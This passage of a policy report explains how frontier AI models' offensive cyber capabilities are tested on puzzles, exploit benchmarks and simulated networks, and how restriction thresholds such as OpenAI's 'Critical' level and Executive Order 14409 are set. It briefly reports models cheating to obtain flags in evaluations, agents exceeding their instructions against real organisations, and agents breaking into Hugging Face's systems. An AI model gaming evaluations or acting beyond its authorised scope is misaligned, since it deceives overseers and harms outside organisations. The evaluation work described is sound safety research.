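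One argument for a narrow list is that testing capacity is limited. CAISI has a tiny budget, and testing for two hazards well may provide more protection than testing for ten badly. Every extra entry also gives officials a possible ground for interfering with a general-purpose technology. This is especially worrying for political influence, because a government that can delay a model for being too persuasive has an interest in which arguments the model makes. OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

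One side is mainly talking about what to measure and the other about what to restrict, so they disagree less than they appear to. Measuring persuasion or re-identification costs some money but takes nothing away from users, while restricting them takes away a great deal and may stop few of the people likely to do serious harm. It makes sense to measure a wide range of capabilities and restrict far fewer. Cyber attack belongs on both lists, and codebreaking is a strong candidate for both. OpenAI's research categories already work somewhat like this, since they can include a capability while the company develops a threat model and a test for it. OpenAI should have moved persuasion to these categories when it removed it from the tracked list.

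## How offensive cyber capability is measured

Offensive cyber capability is easier to test than the other capabilities, because a model can attack a practice system and testers can see whether it got in. The practice systems have had to become much harder. UK AISI began in 2023 by asking models questions about hacking, then set them puzzles, and now has them attack whole simulated networks. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

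### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model succeeds if it finds the weakness and uses it to retrieve the flag. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code.

UK AISI has 96 of these puzzles. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time. Of those, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and eight suit experts with more than ten. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had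 just announced, succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at the expert puzzles.

Puzzles are easy to run and score, but they always contain a weakness to find. Tests on real software are closer to what attackers face. Some give the model a known flaw and require it to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, does this with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on this benchmark Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

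Other tests give the model a current product and a goal, and leave it to find a way in. FrontierCyber, a suite from the testing company Irregular, has 226 such challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software.

Success on FrontierCyber is strong evidence of danger, because the same products are in use outside the test. Failure is harder to interpret, since nobody knows in advance whether a target has a flaw that anyone could find. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its labels predicted very little for Sol, which solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium and 17 per cent of the hard. Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent, so it also did better on hard challenges than on medium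 ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, "Elite".

A real intruder also has to move from one machine to the next, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. Testers measure these skills on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without touching real systems.

### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's "The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

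An evaluation begins when the developer supplies a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a particular point in development. In their July 2026 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI had the outer safeguards switched off on the American models with private parameters. This reduces refusals but may not end them, because a model can also learn to refuse during training.

A language model only produces text, so the testers then connect it to a computer through a program called a scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study of attacks on simulated networks, for example, the model starts with control of a machine that has standard security tools. It is given the address of the network's entry point, but no map of the network and no passwords for the machines inside.

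The testers also limit computing, allowing up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at "The Last Ones". No model can process that much text at once, so the scaffold replaces older material with a summary that the model writes.

Most recent models have had ten attempts at the range and five at each puzzle, because a model takes a different path each time and may succeed or fail by luck. A program scores each attempt by checking whether the model has captured the flag or counting how many of the 32 steps it has completed. The model gets confirmation when it succeeds but no hints about partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

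Automatic scoring leaves little room for opinion, but a model can obtain a flag without using the skill the puzzle was meant to test. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of the attempts before trusting the scores. The final report gives the average number of steps and the number of attempts that reached the end.

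### Results on "The Last Ones"

| Model | Results published | Attempts that reached the end | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

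The first version of Mythos Preview took roughly 220 steps in ten attempts. Three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from the three complete runs. A government worried about intrusions should pay more attention to the number of complete runs than to the average number of steps.

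The later version of Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one on both UK AISI ranges. It completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the improvement on both ranges suggests a real difference. A developer that keeps training a model after sending it to testers may therefore release a more capable version than the one they tested.

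By summer, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", according to UK AISI and CAISI. The best two did so in six and seven out of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, so the range can measure little further improvement. As of late October 2026, UK AISI had published no range results for newer models on its blog.

The best public evidence on a newer model comes from Irregular, whose CyScenarioBench tests models on multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of its attempts, compared with 27 per cent for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten long scenarios at least once. These results cannot be compared with those from "The Last Ones", because the tasks are different.

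### The cyber time horizon

To compare models over several years, testers need a scale that remains useful after models master a set of tasks. UK AISI measures tasks by how long human experts would need to complete them. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it has an 80 per cent chance of success.

UK AISI gives every puzzle a human completion time, using measured times from experts for more than a third of the puzzles and experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all of them and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80 per cent. At 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. The 16 minutes is the time an expert would need, not the time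 the model takes, and the result applies only to tasks like those in the test.

UK AISI plots the horizons of the leading models against time to estimate how quickly they double. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, then 4.7 months in February 2026 for the period since late 2024. The revision raised the implied annual growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

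Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to cyber attack with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The similar results from three sets of tasks are good evidence that progress has been fast. However, all three measure difficulty by how long tasks take people, and some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for models, while some that take people longer are easy.

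The evidence is much weaker at the top of the scale. Only six of UK AISI's puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have been timed on any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The test can show that these models exceed the old trend, but not by how much.

CAISI puts different tests on one scale in another way, by combining the results into a score on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A 400-point gain would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50 per cent (even odds) to about 91 per cent (ten to one). This method doesn't require anyone to guess how long a human would take, but the score means little to people outside the field, and a minister would find "two hours of expert work" easier to understand.

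### What a larger budget does to a score

Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon depends on the limit of 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI deliberately chose a low limit because without one, the newest models solve too many puzzles for anyone to calculate their horizons. The limit makes models comparable, but the resulting horizons understate what the models can do.

A score depends on the token budget, so it is better understood as a curve. For puzzles, the score at a budget of t tokens is S(t) = n(t)/N, where N is the number of attempts and n(t) is the number that succeed within t tokens. Suppose a model makes five attempts. Three succeed, after 3, 8 and 40 million tokens, and two fail. Its score is 20 per cent at a budget of 5 million tokens, 40 per cent at 10 million and 60 per cent at 50 million.

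UK AISI and Irregular tested the effect of larger token budgets on their private tasks, using models released up to November 2025. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). About 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

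Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In UK AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 25 points at the same rate would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

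A small token budget lowers measured performance most on long tasks. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model has completed "The Last Ones", a test that involves taking over a network, with less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could take over the network. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

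Progress also looks faster when models are given more computing, because newer models gain more from it than older ones do. Among models from the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. A trend that much steeper would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

A tester can check whether a budget was large enough by looking at how fast the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the full budget T with the score at half of it:

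g = (y(T) − y(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the last doubling of tokens raised a score from 60 to 63 per cent, g is 3 divided by log10(2), or about 10. A value below 1 is treated as nearly flat. On UK AISI's puzzles, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. On "The Last Ones", two of the five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens, Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it could get no further, and the later version of Mythos Preview apparently because it was already completing most of the steps.

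Cost is a poor reason to test models with a small token budget. In the tests with Irregular, UK AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 96 puzzles would cost about $4,800. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Even CAISI could afford many such runs, although harder tasks will cost more.

An attacker would pay similar prices. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $85 an attempt, a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost about $280 per success, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. A test with a small budget may show what a casual user could do, but it is weak evidence of what a criminal group or a foreign government could do.

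### What the ranges leave out

From the first completed runs, UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and it doesn't penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also deliberately built in an attack path, which a real network may not have. However, a large company has many more machines and employees, any of which might provide a way in.

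Irregular's results suggest that defenders would make a difference. Irregular tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection, separately from other skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of its evasion attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51 per cent, even though Astra did much better at nearly everything else. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems". Both accounts can be true only if a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, and neither gives outsiders a clear way to tell which description fits a particular hospital or bank.

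A failed run can also mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a test range that imitates an organisation running industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial controls, such as those in power stations. A later version of the model completed the range within weeks.

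Testers are now adding defences to their tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* puts a second AI agent on the network to defend it. UK AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. In July 2026, it also described trying several frontier models on a test copy of its own cloud platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. These tests are more realistic but harder to interpret, because the score depends on the defender as well as the attacker. Testers will have to keep the defence fixed to compare models from different years.

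### Why biology has to rely on proxies

Despite these omissions, a cyber range lets a model carry out a complete attack. The simulated network can run the same software as a real one, so breaking into it takes the same skill. Testers can wipe the machines and start again. Nobody gets hurt as long as the network stays isolated, although agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions and acted against real organisations.

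A harmless copy of a dangerous virus cannot fully test whether someone could make the dangerous one, so testers measure parts of the work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-holding experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving lab problems. Even the long trial with novices used a harmless virus and did not combine the steps into one project.

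Cyber tests also partly avoid the problem of measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps a person. Testers in biology need to measure it because a person has to do the laboratory work. A model that takes over a network by itself has supplied nearly all the skill, and its user may need little more than access and a few instructions. The tests are less informative about a skilled hacker working with a model, who could probably achieve more than either alone.

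Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can with an exploit, which either works or fails. By contrast, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by a separate model, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only about 0.3 points. Cyber testers therefore have more reason than most to worry about setting too small a token budget.

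But a simulation covers only the intrusion, not how long a hospital would take to recover or how many patients would suffer. Estimates of how severe the harm could be therefore still depend on judgement, in cyber security as in biology.

### Secret tasks and outside checking

UK AISI and Irregular keep most of their tasks private. If a puzzle and its solution appear online, a later model may learn the answer in training and score well without being more skilled. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, either to raise its score or to make it fail them in a government test. Secrecy also protects the public when the tasks involve real software. Irregular withheld the technical details of the flaws Astra found because they might still be present in systems people use.

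Testers can't keep their tasks completely secret when the developer hosts the model, even if they publish nothing. The tasks pass through the developer's servers, and the testers have to trust the developer not to keep them.

Keeping the tasks private means that outsiders cannot check them for faults. A faulty puzzle that nobody could solve lowers every model's score, and one with an unintended shortcut raises it. The time horizon is especially hard to verify, because well over half of its human times could be experts' estimates, and independent experts cannot test those estimates by trying the puzzles themselves. Sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, responded by compiling the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).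 Such a review can check whether different tests agree, but it cannot reveal a fault in a task that only the testers have seen.

Public tests such as ExploitBench are useful because anyone can examine them, but they age quickly because newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the flaws and their fixes. A mixture of public and private tests works better than either alone, and UK AISI and CAISI used one for Kimi K3. UK AISI and Irregular also found the same effect of larger budgets on separate private tasks, which gave outsiders some reason to believe the result.

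Testers could make their results easier to check without revealing current tasks. They can publish the budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and UK AISI has called for more openness about budgets in particular. They could also let another government's testers try the tasks, and release old tasks once models can reliably solve them, so that researchers can check past scores. The classified benchmarks that the NSA uses under Executive Order 14409 allow much less of this, and a developer that disputes a result may have no way to show what went wrong.

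## How thresholds for restriction are set

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back. A cyber range can show that a model takes over a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts, but not whether that rate justifies restricting the model. The threshold can be an amount of computing, a test score, a degree of uplift or an estimate of expected harm, and each has different weaknesses.

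### What a threshold can measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the EU threshold and far below the American one.

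A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and would fall below the American threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computing that users add after training. In UK AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone raised the leading models' time horizon from about two hours to 14. Governments can use training compute to help decide which models to test, but it is little help in deciding which ones to restrict.

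Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they go out of date quickly. On one set of capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A developer that had set its limit at 50 per cent in August would have had at most three months before a model passed it. Scores also have a ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so that benchmark cannot distinguish it from a stronger model. Developers seldom have a good reason to choose 50 per cent over 40 or 70, because nobody knows how much damage corresponds to each score.

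An uplift threshold avoids some of this, but human trials are slow, and the threshold has to specify whose uplift counts. A model might turn a beginner into a passable hacker and do nothing for a foreign intelligence service, or the reverse. A large relative uplift can also be misleading, because doubling somebody's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million matters much less than raising it from 20 to 30 per cent.

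Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. It is in principle the right quantity to use, because it is what people care about. But there are no records of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to estimate the probability, so two careful people can differ by a factor of ten without either contradicting the evidence. Expected harm is also the same for a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths as for 100 certain deaths, though many people would pay more to avoid the first.

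OpenAI combines these approaches. Its *Preparedness Framework* starts with a way severe harm could happen, describes the capability that would make it possible, and uses tests as signs that a model may have that capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because no single score determines the outcome, the threshold is harder to game, but it is also harder for outsiders to check.

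### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". In general, a "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a "Critical" one creates a new kind of danger.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" in cyber security if it removes bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. The model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. At this level, OpenAI worries mostly that there would be many more attacks of a familiar sort and that defenders might not keep up.

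A model also reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human help, it can produce zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that a single actor could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

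Because either route is enough, a model that is excellent at finding flaws but mediocre at planning a campaign would still meet the threshold. That seems right, since a person can do the planning.

If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical" standard.

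The line between "High" and "Critical" is unclear because it depends on how many systems count as "many" and when a "reasonably hardened" target becomes a hardened one. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* makes it less clear by including in "High" models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems. "Critical" then differs from "High" in breadth, severity and the absence of a human, which are all matters of degree.

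### How Astra came to be rated Critical

In late 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach "High" in cyber security. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as "High", as a precaution. The company also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High".

In early August, a few days of evaluations, together with experts' assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around its more capable models, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

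By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was limited evidence, because the model might have seen the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 software. Astra ran code of its choice on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

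Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are alarming and are much better evidence than a benchmark score, but they don't quite match the definition. The definition calls for exploits of every severity in many critical systems, whereas the published evidence covers one browser, one operating system and the V8 flaws. All of it concerns finding and exploiting flaws, not devising new strategies for a whole attack. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published,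 and when the definition is this loose, it is better to rate a model too high than too low. But a less cautious company could have rated the model only "High" on the same results without obviously breaking the rule.

The consequences are harder to assess than the rating. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It had paused some training for two weeks after agents based on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the biggest of these on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra "Critical", and released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

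This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI believed it had them by the time of the formal designation. The statement of 7 August therefore changed how the company worked more than the declaration of 1 September did. OpenAI also wrote the "Critical" standard, decided what would satisfy it and judged that it had been satisfied, all within 25 days of its first warning.

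### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.1's strongest cyber capabilities to vetted users, even though its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. For customers, the result is similar to OpenAI's treatment of Astra. The difference is that Anthropic could drop its restriction without violating a published cyber threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, sets a cyber threshold that a model reaches if it provides enough uplift in high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, which describes what a model can do, this one depends on the consequences of people having the model. It allows for the possibility that a very capable model adds little danger because attackers already have something as good. It also requires the company to estimate what attackers would do,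 which is much harder to test than whether an exploit works.

The three companies could therefore agree on every test result for a model and still give it different formal treatment. A government that relied on their ratings would need to translate between them, which can't be done exactly.

### Restricting when danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI acts when it cannot show that a model is safe enough. It applied this precautionary principle to ChatGPT agent in biology, and again a year later in its August statement about Astra.

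The best argument for OpenAI's rule is that it gives developers who want to release models freely a reason to pay for better tests. If developers had to restrict a model only after proving it dangerous, they would benefit from weak tests, which would seldom prove anything. Under OpenAI's rule, the restrictions stay in place when weak tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous.

A threshold based on what testers "cannot rule out" needs to specify a success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts to complete "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt were q, the chance of ten failures in a row would be (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 26 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that would succeed one time in four. To bring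 this upper limit on q below 1 per cent, the testers would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $25,000 at the Opus 4.6 price of $85 per full attempt.

Any large developer can afford to repeat its tests, but repetition only reduces the effect of luck. It does not help if the testers used poor tools or if the simulated network is unlike the bank an attacker would target. Some doubt will always remain about a capable model, so a company that took the rule literally would have to restrict every capable model. In practice, each company accepts some level of doubt, and OpenAI did not state its level in its announcements on Astra.

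The rule is easiest to defend when acting on it causes little disruption. In August, OpenAI's precautions were mainly tighter security and monitoring inside the company, which took nothing away from customers. Restricting who can use a model is more disruptive. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intends and might slow or stop defensive security work.

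### Weighing harm against what users lose

A fuller rule would compare the two sides. Let p be the probability that unrestricted release leads to a severe harm, H the size of that harm, and r the share of the expected harm that the restriction would prevent. Let B be the ordinary benefit that legitimate users lose and D the defensive benefit lost, meaning the harm that defenders would have prevented with the model. A developer should restrict the model when

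p × r × H > B + D

The table uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. They cover one year, and amounts are in billions of dollars. The probability and size of the harm are the same in every column.

| | Biology: closed to the public | Cyber: closed to everyone outside the company | Cyber: open to vetted defenders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of severe harm (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Size of the harm (H) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
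| Share prevented by the restriction (r) | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Expected harm avoided (p × r × H) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary benefit lost (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Defensive benefit lost (D) | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Total benefit lost (B + D) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Does the rule favour restriction? | Yes | No | Yes |

In biology, the restriction avoids $1.2 billion of expected harm and costs $0.6 billion, so it is worth having. In cyber security, the danger is as likely and as large as in biology, but closing the model to everyone avoids $0.8 billion of expected harm and costs $2 billion, so the restriction does more harm than good.

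The thresholds for cyber and biological models differ mostly because defenders can make quicker use of a cyber model. A defender who finds a flaw in widely used software can report it, and once the maker has fixed it and people have installed the update, attackers can no longer use it. Withholding the model from defenders therefore leaves flaws unfixed. Biological defenses take longer. A model might well help researchers design a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. OpenAI's framework notes that society has few safeguards against a highly dangerous new biological agent.

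The share of harm prevented, r, also differs in the example, because a determined hacker can use other tools. This difference does not determine the result, since with r at 60 per cent in cyber security too, the restriction would avoid $1.2 billion of harm but cost $2 billion.

The last column shows why trusted access is attractive. The restriction prevents slightly less harm, because some attackers will get in through a vetted account, but defenders keep most of what they need. The loss to defenders falls by three-quarters, which makes restriction worthwhile again. This is roughly the reasoning behind giving a small group of testers early access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

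Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten, so the rule is more useful for finding how high p must be before restriction is justified. That threshold is B + D divided by r × H, which comes to 0.5 per cent for biology, 2.5 per cent for closing the cyber model to everyone, and about 0.7 per cent for closing it to all but vetted defenders. To decide whether to close the cyber model to everyone, officials then need to agree only on whether p is above or below 2.5 per cent. If they believe it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the calculation doesn't settle the matter, but they can see what they disagree about.

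When the expected harms and benefits of release are close, there are reasons to lean towards caution. A developer can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but cannot undo an attack or recall an open-weight model. The people who would suffer from an attack on a hospital are also mostly not the people who gain from a better coding assistant, and a total in dollars doesn't show this. But a long delay is also risky, because someone else may release a similar model with weaker safeguards before defenders have used the delayed one.

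### What Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its threshold determines which models the US government asks to see early and which ones defenders may get before other users. Passing the threshold does not by itself restrict a model.

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments, with the NSA acting for Defense, 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers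 "as appropriate".

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order's stated purpose for the partners' early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure. An earlier section directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access puts the defensive side of the decision rule into policy by letting defenders start fixing flaws before the public has the model.

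Nothing in Section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), says this rules out an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but that the order still builds much of the structure a mandatory system would need. That is a fair reading, because once the government has a benchmark, a threshold and a place to test models, Congress could make their use compulsory with a fairly short law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge a designation.

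An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days for review instead of 30. Trump withdrew that draft in May without signing it and said it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development, according to the Hoover Institution. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* attributes the shorter period to pushback from AI companies.

Thirty days is enough to run a model through a cyber range many times, but much less adequate for dealing with any flaws the tests find. The Brennan Center points out that the government's testers and the developer may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, that fixes take time to reach users, and that nobody knows what happens if the period ends before they agree. The order appears to let the developer go ahead in that case.

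### The framework that the White House has not published

On 3 August, the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and observers had expected to read it. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to share a document with everybody just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

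Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed at a White House meeting the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the government would take part.

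They also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes customers more likely to get the version the government tested. But a company about to launch has the least time and desire to change anything.

The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on security grounds. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, and the only chance to act on open-weight models is before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the exclusion seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American framework could have covered American developers of open models, though it was never likely to bring in Chinese ones. Some of the American developers are unhappy to be left out, because customers may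 prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

By September, a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). There was no sign of a change by early December, when officials met AI companies to set dates under a separate voluntary accord. The White House's account of that 3 December meeting, as summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), covered auditors, internal controls and board reviews, but not publication of the framework.

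### Whether the threshold should be secret

There is a reasonable case for keeping a cyber threshold secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it, and the test tasks may contain unfixed flaws. A foreign government could also infer from the threshold alone which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which it already has.

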